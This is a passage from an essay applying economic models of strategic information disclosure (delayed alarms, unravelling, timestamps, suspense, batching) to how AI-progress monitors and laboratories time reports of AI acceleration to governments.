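With the delayed alarm, the government avoids acting too early but always acts 4.3 months too late. The two effects cancel out exactly, so the government is no better off than it would be without the monitor. The same is true of pipetting, the strategy that Orlov and colleagues describe. The table leaves out the response window. If the window opens with the event, a delay of 4.3 months removes 30 percent of a response's value when the window lasts 12 months on average, and 76 percent when it lasts three.

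A government that already suspects the event has happened needs some news at once. If it starts with a belief of 0.5 that the event has happened, the laboratory's best rule is to reveal the event immediately in 57 percent of the cases in which it has. If the government hears nothing at that point, its belief falls to 0.3, and the laboratory uses the delayed alarm from then on.

Ely also considers an event that can end. Suppose that acceleration sometimes stalls, but in the long run is under way often enough to keep an uninformed government's belief above its threshold. Once the government knows that acceleration is under way, the laboratory issues an all-clear whenever it stops, and occasionally when it has not. The laboratory issues just enough false all-clears that each all-clear lowers the government's belief to exactly 0.3, so 30 percent of them are wrong.

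All of these rules require commitment, because the laboratory would rather stay quiet when the time comes to raise the delayed alarm. It could commit itself by giving an outside body the data and instructions to publish after a fixed delay, so a reliable release date does not prove that the date serves the government.

The same formula applies to a monitor that shares the government's goals and wants to hold a finding only while it checks the data. If everyone knows that the monitor publishes d months after detecting a change, then while it is silent, the probability that acceleration has already begun is 1 − exp(−λd). With a one-month hold, that probability is 8 percent if people expect acceleration in 12 months and 28 percent if they expect it in three. With a three-month hold, the figures are 22 and 63 percent. In the last case, a government with a threshold of 0.3 should act without waiting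 for the monitor. So t\* is also the longest hold that keeps the probability during silence from exceeding the government's threshold, and it gets shorter as people come to expect acceleration sooner.

### A delay that shrinks over time

Ely's government has only two options, but a real one can tighten or loosen its rules every month. The sender may then also want the government to know the facts, because a well-informed government sets better rules for everyone. Ball (2023), in *Dynamic Information Provision*, studies such a relationship, in which the receiver wants to match a changing quantity and the sender wants the receiver's choice to be higher by a fixed amount. The sender can't pay the receiver to choose higher, but it can threaten to stop providing information.

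For example, suppose the government has an ideal level of strictness for AI rules, which depends on the current pace of progress, and an evaluator wants the rules to be 3 points stricter. There are two periods, and this ideal level changes between them with a variance of 1. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the level chosen and its own ideal. In the first period, the evaluator gives the government some information and recommends a level. If the government ignores the recommendation, the evaluator gives it no information in the second period.

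The government will accept rules that are b points stricter than it would like if b² is no greater than its loss from being uninformed later. That loss is v + 1, where v is the uncertainty that the first report leaves. If the evaluator reports everything at the start, v is 0 and the evaluator can obtain at most 1 extra point. If it reports vaguely enough to make v equal 1.25, it can obtain 1.5 points. This is its best plan, because with any more vagueness it would lose more from badly fitted rules than it gained from stricter ones. In the second period it has nothing left to bargain for and discloses everything.

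Ball finds that when the relationship has no end date, the sender should at first report the true state with a delay, which shrinks to zero by a finite date. Saving the best information for last helps the sender because the prospect of receiving it rewards every earlier concession, much as deferred pay rewards earlier work. After that date, the sender reports without delay but still demands a concession, because the state keeps changing and the receiver's information would soon be out of date if the reports stopped. If the disagreement is small compared with how fast the state changes, the sender never delays its reports.

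This is less pessimistic than *Beeps*, where the delay never changes. A monitor that benefits from well-fitted rules has a reason to phase out its delay, so a delay that never shrinks suggests that the monitor gains from keeping officials uninformed. The model also applies only when the receiver has no other source for the data. A government that can get the data from a second evaluator, or demand it by law, has no reason to make concessions to the first.

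### Silence without a promise

Most monitors have made no binding promise about when they will publish. Their silence can still be informative if people know the monitors have evidence. Suppose a laboratory has finished a study of how much AI speeds up its research. Every speed-up between 1 and 3 times is equally likely, and the laboratory wants the government to believe the speed-up is small.

If the government took silence to mean an average result of 2, a laboratory with a result below 2 would publish. Silence would then imply a result between 2 and 3, or 2.5 on average, so a laboratory with 2.3 would publish as well. The same reasoning applies at every later step, until only a laboratory with the worst possible result gains nothing by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom established it in 1980 and 1981.

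In 1985, Ronald Dye pointed out that unravelling can fail if the sender may have no evidence. Suppose there is only a 75 percent chance that the laboratory has finished its study. It then does best to publish a result below about 2.33 and withhold anything higher. If the laboratory is silent, it is equally likely to have no result, which implies an average of 2, or to be withholding a bad one, which implies an average of 2.67. The government therefore estimates 2.33, so a laboratory with a higher result prefers to stay silent.

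In this example, the laboratory hides a third of its possible results. If the government were 99 percent sure that the study existed, the laboratory would hide only the worst 9 percent. A government can therefore obtain much of the evidence by finding out which studies a laboratory has completed, without seeing any data in advance. This helps less if the laboratory can avoid running the study, as it can in the model of Orlov and colleagues.

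Dye's argument concerns a single decision about whether to publish. When the sender can also choose the date, other information may reach the public first. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, summarise a 2011 model by Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer in which waiting is valuable because, if favourable outside news arrives, the sender never has to publish its own worse evidence. A laboratory with a worrying result could wait for the next public benchmark, hoping that an unimpressive score would make disclosure unnecessary.

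### Evidence with and without a date

Evidence about the pace of AI progress becomes outdated, so its age matters as much as its content. A January study that found no acceleration is weak evidence of the pace in July. Kolb and Zhou ask how a sender behaves with and without a timestamp, meaning verifiable proof of when the sender obtained its evidence.

In the model, good evidence makes the sender look better and bad evidence makes it look worse. For a laboratory that wants to avoid regulation, data showing no acceleration are good evidence and data showing acceleration are bad. For an evaluator that wants the government to act, the labels are reversed.

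The hidden state switches between good and bad at random. The sender obtains one piece of evidence at a random date, showing the state on that date. It can publish the evidence whenever it likes or never, and it cannot commit to a rule for when to publish. At every moment it wants the receiver to think the state is currently good.

When evidence is timestamped, the sender publishes good evidence immediately. Waiting would only leave the receiver with a lower belief in the meantime, because the date would show how old the evidence was. An evaluator that wants early action would therefore report a month of fast AI progress at once, since it could not present that month as current later.

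The sender withholds bad evidence until publishing it would leave the receiver no more pessimistic than continued silence would. The evidence becomes less harmful as it ages, because the bad state may have ended since. Meanwhile, the receiver grows more suspicious of the silence, because a sender with good evidence would already have published it.

This delay can last more than a year. Suppose fast and slow phases of AI progress each last a year on average, the government initially thinks the two equally likely, and a laboratory obtains its evidence after two years on average. Under Kolb and Zhou's equation, the laboratory publishes evidence of a fast phase about 14 months after obtaining it. By then, the government puts the chance that progress is slow at 45 percent with or without the evidence. The laboratory can therefore say that it disclosed everything without changing the government's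 belief about the current pace of progress.

If the bad state is permanent, the sender never publishes bad evidence. This may be the more realistic case for AI, since nobody knows whether self-accelerating progress would stop before it did serious harm. In that case, timestamps alone would not make a reluctant laboratory reveal acceleration, so a government would need a disclosure requirement or its own access to the data.

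Without timestamps, the sender may also hold back good evidence, because it can publish old evidence later as if it were new. Suppose that acceleration has not yet begun with probability p₀, that it will begin in a year on average, and that it will never end. The laboratory has just obtained data showing no acceleration. If it waits for a short time ε, the government's belief that progress is normal stays at p₀ instead of jumping to 1, which costs the laboratory (1 − p₀)ε. When it does publish, the evidence looks more recent than it is, which keeps the government's belief higher from then on. With a discount rate of r, this gain is worth ε/(1 + r). Waiting therefore pays if

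1 − p₀ < 1/(1 + r)

If r is 25 percent a year, the laboratory has a reason to wait whenever p₀ is above 0.2. It has more reason to wait when the government is already fairly confident, because publishing immediately would raise that confidence only slightly.

Kolb and Zhou construct an equilibrium with up to three phases. With the same numbers, all three occur if the government starts out more than 60 percent confident that progress is normal:

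- **Stockpiling:** The laboratory publishes nothing, even if its evidence is reassuring. The government expects this and draws no conclusion from the silence.
- **Purging:** The laboratory releases reassuring evidence at random times, at a rate that eventually rises without limit, until it has cleared the stockpile.
- **Transparency:** The laboratory publishes reassuring evidence as soon as it obtains it.

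The laboratory starts with purging if the government's initial confidence is between 20 and 60 percent, and with transparency if it is lower. During the purge, the government cannot tell whether a reassuring report is a day or several months old. The age matters because, if acceleration takes a year on average to begin, a result that was accurate six months ago has a 61 percent chance of still being accurate.

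If acceleration lasts once it has begun, an evaluator that wants early action would be much less tempted to omit the timestamp from a finding. Omitting it helps when evidence goes out of date, because it makes an old finding look new. But an old finding of lasting acceleration is nearly as alarming as a new one, so the evaluator has little to gain by hiding its age.

Without timestamps, the sender can no longer prove that bad evidence is old, and if senders always published it immediately, the receiver would treat every such release as fresh. Kolb and Zhou show that an impatient sender may instead release bad evidence in bursts. It holds whatever it has until a date when the receiver expects any such evidence to come out, then starts holding evidence again. The evidence ages in the meantime, so releasing it does less damage. In their example, if each state lasts a year on average, the bursts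 are about five months apart. A more impatient sender can wait much longer, and in another equilibrium it never publishes bad evidence because the receiver would assume that any such release was new.

Timestamps thus help the receiver even apart from the information they contain, because they remove the sender's reason to stockpile evidence. They also don't reduce the total payoff the sender expects before it knows what it will find. That expected payoff is the same under every disclosure strategy the receiver correctly anticipates, because her belief must average out to what she would have believed without evidence. A laboratory should therefore be willing to agree to timestamps before it starts measuring.

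That conclusion depends on the sender caring equally about every change in belief. A laboratory that fears a specific intervention cares mostly about whether the government's belief crosses the action threshold, and the delayed alarm in *Beeps* shows how much it can gain from controlling information in that case. It could then have good reason to resist timestamps. The model also assumes a single piece of evidence that reveals the state perfectly. A laboratory with a stream of noisy results could choose which to publish, and accurate dates would not reveal the selection.

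### Why late news is suspicious

A late release can also damage the credibility of the finding itself. In the models so far, everyone can verify the evidence as soon as it appears. But people may need months to find out whether a claim about AI acceleration is true, especially if it rests on confidential records. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) studies claims of this kind.

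In this model, the sender wants the public to believe its claim at a fixed deadline, such as election day. A good sender has a claim that would survive scrutiny, and a bad sender has one that might not. "Good" and "bad" describe whether the claim is sound, not whether the evidence helps the sender. The evidence reaches the sender at a random time, and the sender chooses when to release it. Early release gives the public more time to find flaws, but it also suggests the sender has nothing to hide.

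In the equilibrium that Gratton and colleagues consider most plausible, a good sender releases the material immediately and a bad sender tends to release it later. If both released at the same time, the audience could learn nothing about the sender from the date, so a bad sender would wait to avoid scrutiny. A bad sender accepts longer scrutiny only if releasing early makes people more likely to believe it at first.

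One of their numerical examples shows how much the date can matter. Taking its unit of time as a year, the deadline is 12 months away, the two types of sender are equally likely, and the material arrives after a year on average. If a claim is unsound, public scrutiny exposes it after six months on average. The formula then gives the following beliefs just after the release, before any scrutiny:

| Date of release | Belief that the claim is sound |
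|---|---|
| First 5 months | 100% |
| 6 months | 81% |
| 9 months | 43% |
| 12 months | 34% |

A bad sender never releases its claim in the first five and a half months, because the risk of exposure is too high. Releasing it on the last day is no better than never releasing it, because in both cases the public believes the sender is good with probability 34 percent. Some late claims are sound because the material came late, so the public should discount late claims but not dismiss them.

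Gratton and colleagues tested the prediction on scandals involving first-term US presidents between 1977 and 2008. They dated each scandal by its first mention in the Washington Post, then searched later articles, court decisions and books to see how it turned out. They coded a scandal as real if evidence later confirmed damaging conduct by the president or people close to him, and as fake if a libel case succeeded or the investigations cleared everyone involved.

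More than half of the fake scandals appeared in the last quarter before the election, while the real ones were spread across the term. But there were only 15 scandals, and over the whole term the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.114). It was significant for the ten scandals in the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003), although with so few scandals the result depends heavily on how the researchers coded each one. Their rules did not settle how to code one scandal, so they had to make a judgement, but they found that the overall pattern held either way.

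Gratton and colleagues' second test uses companies selling shares to the public for the first time. A longer gap between announcing the sale and the first day of trading gives investors more time to examine the company. In their model, stronger companies choose longer gaps, and they found that companies with better long-run returns did so. Neither test concerns scientific findings, but the share sales are the closer comparison because the company being examined chooses how much time outsiders have to check its claims.

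The lesson for AI depends on which deadline the audience has in mind. If a warning about acceleration or a laboratory's reassuring report appears two days before a vote on AI legislation, nobody has time to examine it. Readers should ask when the monitor obtained the data. Even a monitor that held a sound finding for honest reasons will face suspicion unless it can answer that question.

### Dates, regular notices and leaks

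A monitor can protect its credibility by publishing the date it obtained each finding and the reason for any delay. Disputes over such dates are common. Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2016), in an earlier draft of their paper, describe how, six days before the 2012 presidential election, the Russian broadcaster Channel One reported a plot to kill Vladimir Putin. The channel said it had received the information ten days earlier but did not explain the delay, and commentators doubted the whole story.

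People may not believe a monitor's own account of when it received its evidence. In October 2016, 11 days before the US presidential election, FBI director James Comey announced that the bureau was reopening its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He wrote that he had learned of the new material only the day before, but his critics claimed that the FBI had had it for weeks, as Gratton and colleagues recount. A monitor can avoid such a dispute by creating proof when the data arrive. For example, it could give an outside body a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The hash doesn't reveal the finding, but anyone can later use it to confirm that the file existed on that date.

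The proof should cover every reading, including those the monitor does not plan to publish. Otherwise a laboratory could register only the results it liked. The proof should also give both the dates when the data were collected and the date of the analysis, because a study completed yesterday may describe how the company worked last spring.

Regular notices can remove the ambiguity that Dye identified. A monitor might state on the first of every month which measurements it has completed and whether any of them suggests acceleration. Others can later check a claim of "nothing to report", whereas silence could mean that the monitor found nothing, measured nothing or decided not to publish. If a notice doesn't appear, people have a reason to ask why.

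The notices must come often enough to reassure the audience. Suppose a monitor detects acceleration as soon as it begins, spends two weeks checking, and issues a notice every month. Just before the next notice, the audience may be unaware of anything that happened in the past six weeks. If people expect acceleration in 12 months on average, there is a 12 percent chance that it has already begun. If they expect it in three months, the chance is 39 percent, which is above the 30 percent threshold in the earlier example. Weekly notices would reduce that chance to about 22 percent.

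Honest notices make it difficult to check a finding quietly. A monitor with an alarming result cannot truthfully say it has nothing to report, and if it says it is reviewing something, people will draw conclusions. Suppose the government puts the probability of acceleration at 0.2, and the monitor opens a review 90 percent of the time if acceleration is real and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. News of the review raises that probability to 0.43 before anyone has checked the data.

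The monitor can avoid this by treating every reading the same way. If it always spends two weeks on checks, whatever the reading shows, people can't infer the result from the fact that a review is under way. The notice can list the readings under review and each one's release date. If the monitor speeds up reassuring results and takes longer over alarming ones, people will learn to treat a longer review as a warning.

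A monitor that holds back a finding also risks a leak. If 20 people know about the finding and each has an independent 1 percent chance of disclosing it in any month, the chance of a leak is 18 percent in one month and 45 percent in three. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why holding a finding back for a long time is riskier than it may look to someone who trusts each colleague.

A leaked finding can do more harm than an early publication. Readers may see the alarming number without its uncertainty range, and they also learn that the monitor was withholding it. They can no longer assume that the monitor's silence means it has no evidence, so its later silences will seem more worrying. The leaker may also have their own aims. Ball gives the example of a source who promises further leaks to get slanted coverage from a news outlet. The outlet depends on that source only as long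 as the monitor withholds the rest of the evidence.

Before the monitor starts withholding a finding, it should prepare a version that it could publish within hours. This version would include the data it can share, the date it obtained them, the checks it has not finished and the planned release date. At the start of the hold, the monitor could also give the document in confidence to officials who would have to respond. This would let them prepare, but it would increase the number of people who might leak it. If the finding leaks, the monitor should publish the prepared version immediately, even if the checks are incomplete. Refusing to comment would no longer keep the finding secret, and the monitor's audience would have to judge the evidence from whatever part the leaker chose to release.

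## Releasing evidence in batches or in steps

A publication schedule can delay a warning even if nobody wants to hide it. If a monitor reports every quarter, a finding from the first week of the quarter goes unpublished for almost three months. The harm from this delay depends on the length of the interval and on what the monitor does when it finds something alarming between reports.

### What a reporting calendar costs

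Suppose the responder gives acceleration a probability of 0.2 and will act once that probability reaches 0.5. The monitor measures the pace of AI progress once a month. A fast reading is twice as likely when acceleration is real as when it is not, so it doubles the odds of acceleration, while a slow reading halves them. If every reading is fast, the responder's belief depends on the release schedule as follows.

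| Month | Each reading released on arrival | Quarterly reports | Annual reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 12 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The evidence is strong enough for her to act in month 2, but she learns this in month 3 if reports are quarterly and in month 12 if they are annual. By the response-window formula, a response loses 8 percent of its value from the one-month wait if the window averages 12 months, and 28 percent if it averages three. It loses 57 and 96 percent, respectively, from the ten-month wait.

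The decisive evidence could arrive at any point in the interval. If all points are equally likely, the average wait is half an interval. With an interval of T months and a hazard rate of h, the average loss is

1 − (1 − exp(−hT))/(hT)

| Calendar | Average wait | Average loss with a 12-month window | Average loss with a 3-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 2 weeks | 4% | 15% |
| Quarterly | 6 weeks | 12% | 37% |
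| Annual | 6 months | 37% | 75% |

A monitor can avoid most of this loss with an out-of-cycle release rule. It publishes routine findings on its usual schedule, but publishes within two weeks if new readings would move the responder's belief across her action threshold. In the example, she would learn the news halfway through the third month under either calendar. The average wait for decisive evidence is then just under two weeks, whether regular reports are quarterly or annual. The average loss is at most 4 percent with the longer window and 15 percent with the shorter one.

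The monitor may not know the responder's threshold, and several responders may have different ones. The monitor can instead base the trigger on a change in the evidence, such as a fourfold rise in the odds since the last report, which two fast readings produce. A matching trigger for a fourfold fall would help a responder who has already begun a costly measure and may want to stop.

The rule also makes silence more informative. Under an ordinary quarterly calendar, the responder's belief stays at 0.2 through month 2 whatever the readings show. If she knows that two fast readings would trigger an early report, she can infer from silence that at least one reading was slow, and her belief falls to about 0.14. She can rely on that inference only if she trusts the monitor to apply the trigger, so someone else should be able to check the calculation.

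### What batching buys

Batching smooths out noise. In the example, a belief that reaches 0.5 in month 2 has an even chance of falling back to 0.33 in month 3. If acceleration is not real, the belief reaches 0.5 at some point in the first quarter 11 percent of the time, but is above 0.5 at the end of the quarter only 4 percent of the time. An out-of-cycle rule brings back the extra false alarms because it also requires checking the data every month.

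The smoothing doesn't help a responder who reasons well, because she already knows that a belief of 0.5 is wrong half the time. Urgun and Whitmeyer allow their sender to report in batches or with coarse labels, and under the conditions of their theorem neither does better than full transparency. The case for batching therefore depends on readers who overreact to single data points. A monthly report that leads with a three-month average would also help those readers, without withholding the latest number from anyone else.

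A publication calendar also gives the monitor less freedom to choose when to publish, and a date fixed a year earlier avoids the suspicion that late claims attract in the model of Gratton and colleagues. The monitor could still leave out an inconvenient measurement by ending its data collection early. It can prevent this by fixing the data cutoff along with the publication date.

Officials may also tire of frequent notices, stop reading them, and miss the one that matters. If progress is normal, a third of the monthly readings in the example are still fast, so an official would see about four "fast" headlines a year that don't indicate acceleration. Three fast readings in the same calendar quarter would occur by chance only about once in seven years. To reduce the risk of fatigue, it is better to publish routine data quietly and keep a separate, rarer format for warnings than to withhold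 the data.

### Releasing one finding in steps

A monitor can also divide a single finding. Suppose the whole finding would quadruple the odds, and the monitor releases it in two parts a month apart, each of which doubles them. The responder's belief goes from 0.2 to 0.33 and then to 0.5, so she acts a month later than she would have on the full finding. If the monitor releases the most informative part first and leaves only details for later, dividing the finding does not delay her. An evaluator could therefore publish the size of a speed-up first and its likely causes later, but should not begin with a vague announcement that something has changed.

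Dividing the evidence changes how the news feels as well as when people can act on it. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, study an audience that follows events for enjoyment and has no decision to make, such as readers of a mystery novel. Suspense looks forward and is greater if the next belief could vary more. Surprise looks back and is greater if the latest belief is further from the previous one. With two possible outcomes and a belief μ in one of them, their main measures are proportional to

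suspense at time t = standard deviation of μₜ₊₁, given what the audience knows at t

surprise at time t = |μₜ − μₜ₋₁|

A match point in tennis is suspenseful before anyone hits the ball. Any surprise comes afterwards.

No schedule can change the expected total of the squared movements in belief. If p is the initial belief and the truth comes out at time T, then

E[(μ₁ − μ₀)²] + … + E[(μ_T − μ_T₋₁)²] = p(1 − p)

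The final belief is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The overall change in belief is the sum of the changes at each step. Squaring that sum also produces products of different steps, but these average to zero because the expected next change in a rational belief is always zero.

For p = 0.2, the total variance is 0.16. A single release that settles the question has a standard deviation of √0.16 = 0.4. Four equal steps each have a variance of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Total suspense is the sum of the standard deviations, so it is 0.4 with one release and 0.8 with four steps. Ely and colleagues show more generally that revealing everything at once produces the least possible suspense and surprise, which is why people dislike spoilers.

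The policy that maximises suspense keeps suspense constant and lowers the remaining uncertainty, μ(1 − μ), by the same amount at each release. With a starting belief of 0.2 and four releases, the policy works as follows.

| Release | Belief if no twist has occurred | Belief if a twist occurs now | Chance of a twist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 5% |
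| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4% |

After most releases, the audience becomes slightly more confident that nothing is happening, but any release could overturn that view. These reversals become larger and rarer over time, and nobody knows the truth until the end.

Under a policy that maximises surprise, uncertainty can rise as well as fall, the belief moves only slightly at each step if there are many of them, and the truth may emerge early. Such a policy is also hard to keep to, because a mystery writer who has spent a whole book pointing to the butler will want to reveal on the last page that the maid did it. If readers expect such tricks, they ignore the early clues, so the writer has to accept that some books will have dull endings.

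A monitor should not aim for either policy. In the suspense table, the monitor has conclusive evidence and deliberately saves it for the fourth report. Ely and colleagues note that people don't want entertainment when the stakes are too high, as when they await the outcome of surgery. But their definitions help a monitor predict how tense its publication days will be. Fewer reports make each day tenser. In the monthly example, the change in the responder's belief has a standard deviation of 0.11 after the first monthly report and 0.19 after the first quarterly report.

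The formula for total movement also lets outsiders check a monitor that publishes its own probabilities. Before the truth comes out, the expected sum of squared changes equals the fall in expected uncertainty. If a published probability goes from 0.2 to 0.5, back to 0.2, up to 0.5 and back to 0.2, its squared changes sum to 0.36, although the uncertainty is the same as at the start. One such series could be bad luck, but a monitor whose forecasts regularly behave like this is probably overreacting to noise.

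### Experiments on suspense and gradual news

People report suspense roughly as the definition predicts. *The critical moment is coming* describes an experiment based on blackjack. Participants saw identical sequences of cards but had different information about the rules, so the same card could matter a great deal to one person and little to another. Their reported suspense followed the variance of their future beliefs, which explained the reports better than several alternatives, including some based only on participants' current uncertainty.

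Whether people want suspense is a separate matter. Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024), in *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, gave 125 students at the University of Maryland a choice of three boxes, some of which contained $10. Each student picked a box and then chose whether the computer would open it first or last, with a minute between boxes. Opening it first settled the matter at once. Opening it last made the news gradual, and the number of prizes determined what kind of news it was:

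- **One prize:** The student starts with a 1/3 chance. If another box turns out to be empty, the chance rises to 1/2, and if it holds the prize, the chance drops to zero. Good news is partial and bad news is final.
- **Two prizes:** The student starts with a 2/3 chance. If another box holds a prize, the chance falls to 1/2, and if it is empty, the student is certain to win. Bad news is partial and good news is final.

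Among the students with a strict preference, 61 percent chose gradual news when there was one prize, but only 41 percent did when there were two. When the computer opened all three boxes together, about 65 percent wanted them opened at the start of the two-minute wait rather than at the end. About a third refused to switch from their preferred option even for 50 cents.

The reversal contradicts a theory in which people simply like suspense or surprise. The two versions offer the same amount of both, because a belief that moves from 1/3 to 1/2 changes as much as one that moves from 2/3 to 1/2. Anyone who chose gradual news in one version should therefore have chosen it in the other. Gul and colleagues propose instead that people give extra weight to the best and worst moments along the way, and enjoy a promising stretch even if it ends badly.

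Duraj and He (2019), in *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, offer another explanation that would produce the same reversal. They assume that each piece of good or bad news has an emotional effect, and that doubling its size less than doubles the effect. Several small disappointments then hurt more than one large one of the same total size. Suppose the pain of bad news is the square root of the change in belief, and a person hopes that AI progress is not accelerating. If their probability that it is accelerating rises from 0.2 to 0.6 all at once, the pain is √0.4, or about 0.63. If it rises in four steps of 0.1, the total pain is 4 × √0.1, or about 1.26, which is twice as much. A monitor that releases alarming evidence in steps to reduce distress could therefore increase it.

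A monitor that cares about its audience's feelings can also lose credibility. In the model of Duraj and He, a sender who cares only about the receiver's feelings and cannot commit to a rule is tempted to offer false hope when the truth is bad, because the immediate pleasure outweighs the extra disappointment later. If the receiver does not feel losses much more strongly than gains, she can believe nothing the sender tells her before the truth comes out.

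Other experiments found different preferences. Gul and colleagues describe one by Florian Zimmermann in which three dice decided whether people won. Forty-five percent wanted all the dice rolled on the first day, 31 percent wanted one rolled each day, and 24 percent wanted them all rolled on the third day. Kirby Nielsen found that people want information earlier if the outcome already exists but they don't know it. That is closer to the position of an official who wonders whether acceleration has begun. Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues found that people generally prefer news that is more decisive when it is good, the opposite of what the Maryland students chose. The last two experiments both set the initial chance of winning at one half, which may explain part of the difference.

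None of this is strong evidence about ministers or regulators. The Maryland students were waiting two minutes to learn whether they had won $10, and nothing they learned could help them win it. Even so, of those who were not indifferent throughout, 22 percent always wanted the earlier news and 13 percent always wanted the later news. A monitor that scheduled its releases to suit officials' feelings would have to guess which they preferred.

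### Schedules for a responder who can act

Models that include a decision are more useful to a monitor, because an official needs a schedule that lets her act well and in time. In one application of their model, Koh and colleagues consider a sender who gains from delay and a responder who wants to match her action to the truth, and they find the sender's best schedule. It can open with what they call suspense generation, in which the sender releases inconclusive news that could still reverse the responder's view.

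Suppose that the responder's belief is 0.2, a correct decision is worth 1 to her, a wrong one is worth 0, and each month of waiting costs her 0.1. If the opening stage lasts a month, her belief drifts down from 0.2 towards 0 unless a twist lifts it to between 0.60 and 0.67. Another twist can send it back down. At the end of the month, there is a 70 percent chance that she knows acceleration is not real. Otherwise her belief is 0.67, and further disclosures persuade her to keep waiting. The value of her position at that point is

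0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.67 − 0.1 = 0.8

She would also have got 0.8 by deciding at the start that acceleration was not real. The month of news was informative, but its benefit exactly offset the loss from waiting.

This also lets the sender do without a binding promise. Koh and colleagues rely on a proof in their companion paper, *Attention capture*, that a plan needs no long-term commitment if the responder is always indifferent between stopping and continuing, because the sender then never owes her a benefit that it could later withdraw. A government therefore can't infer that a laboratory's schedule is generous from the laboratory's willingness to follow it without a contract.

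The schedule generally opens with this inconclusive stage if each further month hurts the responder more than the last and benefits the sender less. If the pattern is reversed, the sender skips the stage and only tells the responder when to stop. Accelerating AI could produce the first pattern by raising the hazard of the response window closing. A laboratory that wanted delay would then have reason to begin with studies that pointed both ways.

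In another application, a central bank knows the return on a risky investment, which lies between 0 and 1, and investors can take a safe return of 0.5 instead. The bank wants them to invest later in a boom and sooner in a slump. Its best policy is to publish the return if it falls within a certain interval and to stay silent otherwise. The interval grows over time until it covers every possible value.

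Suppose all returns are equally likely, the bank wants investors to wait if the return is above 0.75, and investors discount the future by 10 percent a year. Under the equations of Koh and colleagues, the bank immediately publishes any return between about 0.04 and 0.75. If it stays silent, there is an 85 percent chance that the return is above 0.75. The range of returns it publishes then widens to include every possible return in about 20 months, with the highest returns published last.

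The closest parallel in AI would be a government institute that measures progress and fears that news of a boom will attract more investment. The policy would suit a warning system badly, because other officials need to learn of the most extreme acceleration soonest. A short response window would shorten the schedule without changing the order of disclosure. If the window only makes the audience more impatient, an average window of 12 months cuts the 20 months to less than two, and an average window of three months cuts them to about two weeks.

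Koh and colleagues see a similar pattern in real institutions, though their examples illustrate the policy and don't test it. The US Federal Reserve withheld its economic projections in March 2020, at the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Bank of Canada published no base-case forecast that April. But the Bank of Canada gave uncertainty as its reason, which is different from knowing an extreme value and withholding it.

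### A monitor that is still learning

The central bank knows the answer from the start, but a monitor of AI progress usually learns it gradually, from successive readings. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) studies a sender who also learns over time. The sender gathers evidence privately, commits to a disclosure policy, and wants the receiver to adopt a product whether or not it is good. The motivating example is a state that promotes a vaccine while still learning how effective it is.

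In their two-period example, the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver adopts if her belief that it is good reaches 0.72. The sender's first signal is right 75 percent of the time and its second 80 percent. The best policy depends on what adoption in the second period is worth to the sender, as a share of its value in the first:

- **Up to about 62 percent:** The sender persuades as hard as it can at once, and the receiver adopts in the first period with probability 0.53.
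- **Between 62 and 95.5 percent:** It persuades at once with a lower probability, 0.43.
- **Above 95.5 percent:** It says nothing in the first period and uses both signals in the second.

In the middle range, the sender acts on only about four fifths of its favourable first signals. It saves the rest so that it can later combine them with weaker evidence that would not persuade the receiver on its own.

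Each cutoff corresponds to an average length of the response window. Suppose a monitor wants the responder to intervene, and its two signals come a month apart. An intervention next month keeps 95.5 percent of its value if the window averages about 22 months, and 62 percent if it averages about two. The monitor would stay silent at first if the window were longer than 22 months and push for action immediately if it were shorter than two. If the signals came three months apart, these window lengths would be about 65 months and six months.

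An impatient sender may push for action without being fully truthful. In the example, it also recommends adoption after a few unfavourable signals, just enough to bring the receiver's belief down to 0.72. However, Arieli and colleagues prove that if a sender's belief moves up or down by equal steps and the sender is impatient enough, its best policy is to reveal everything it knows in every period until the receiver adopts.

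This result would still hold if the window were short, because a short window makes the sender impatient. But the monthly readings in the earlier example double or halve the odds, so the belief does not move in equal steps. The theorem also assumes that the sender can commit to its policy and that its evidence keeps arriving whatever the receiver does, which an evaluator cannot count on if its access depends on a company's goodwill.

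### Delaying good news so that others act

With several responders, a disclosure schedule can also affect how much evidence is produced. *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (Knoepfle and Salmi, 2024) studies people deciding when to adopt a new technology. Adoption is irreversible, and evidence about the technology comes only from those who have already adopted it, so each person would like the others to go first. A designer who wants the best outcome for everyone controls when the evidence is released but can't invent any.

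The best policy is to publish bad news at once and hold good news until a fixed date. Everyone plans to adopt unless they hear bad news, so publishing it immediately can keep them from adopting by mistake. Good news mostly affects when people adopt. If they expect to hear it early, they have more reason to wait, which slows adoption and leaves less evidence for everyone.

For example, suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being good. Adopting it gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad, so adopting now is worth 0.6. A person who waits a year has a 30 percent chance of hearing bad news in time if the technology is bad, and a payoff in a year counts 90 percent as much as one today. If the designer holds all good news until later, waiting is worth

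0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

She therefore adopts now. But suppose a good technology has a 50 percent chance of producing good news after three months, and the designer publishes that news immediately. She could then adopt after three months instead of 12, and waiting would be worth 0.62, so she would wait.

In the full model, everyone is better off under the policy than under immediate disclosure of all news. Knoepfle and Salmi compare the policy with clinical trials, in which researchers publish evidence of a treatment's benefits at a date set in advance but must report serious harm immediately.

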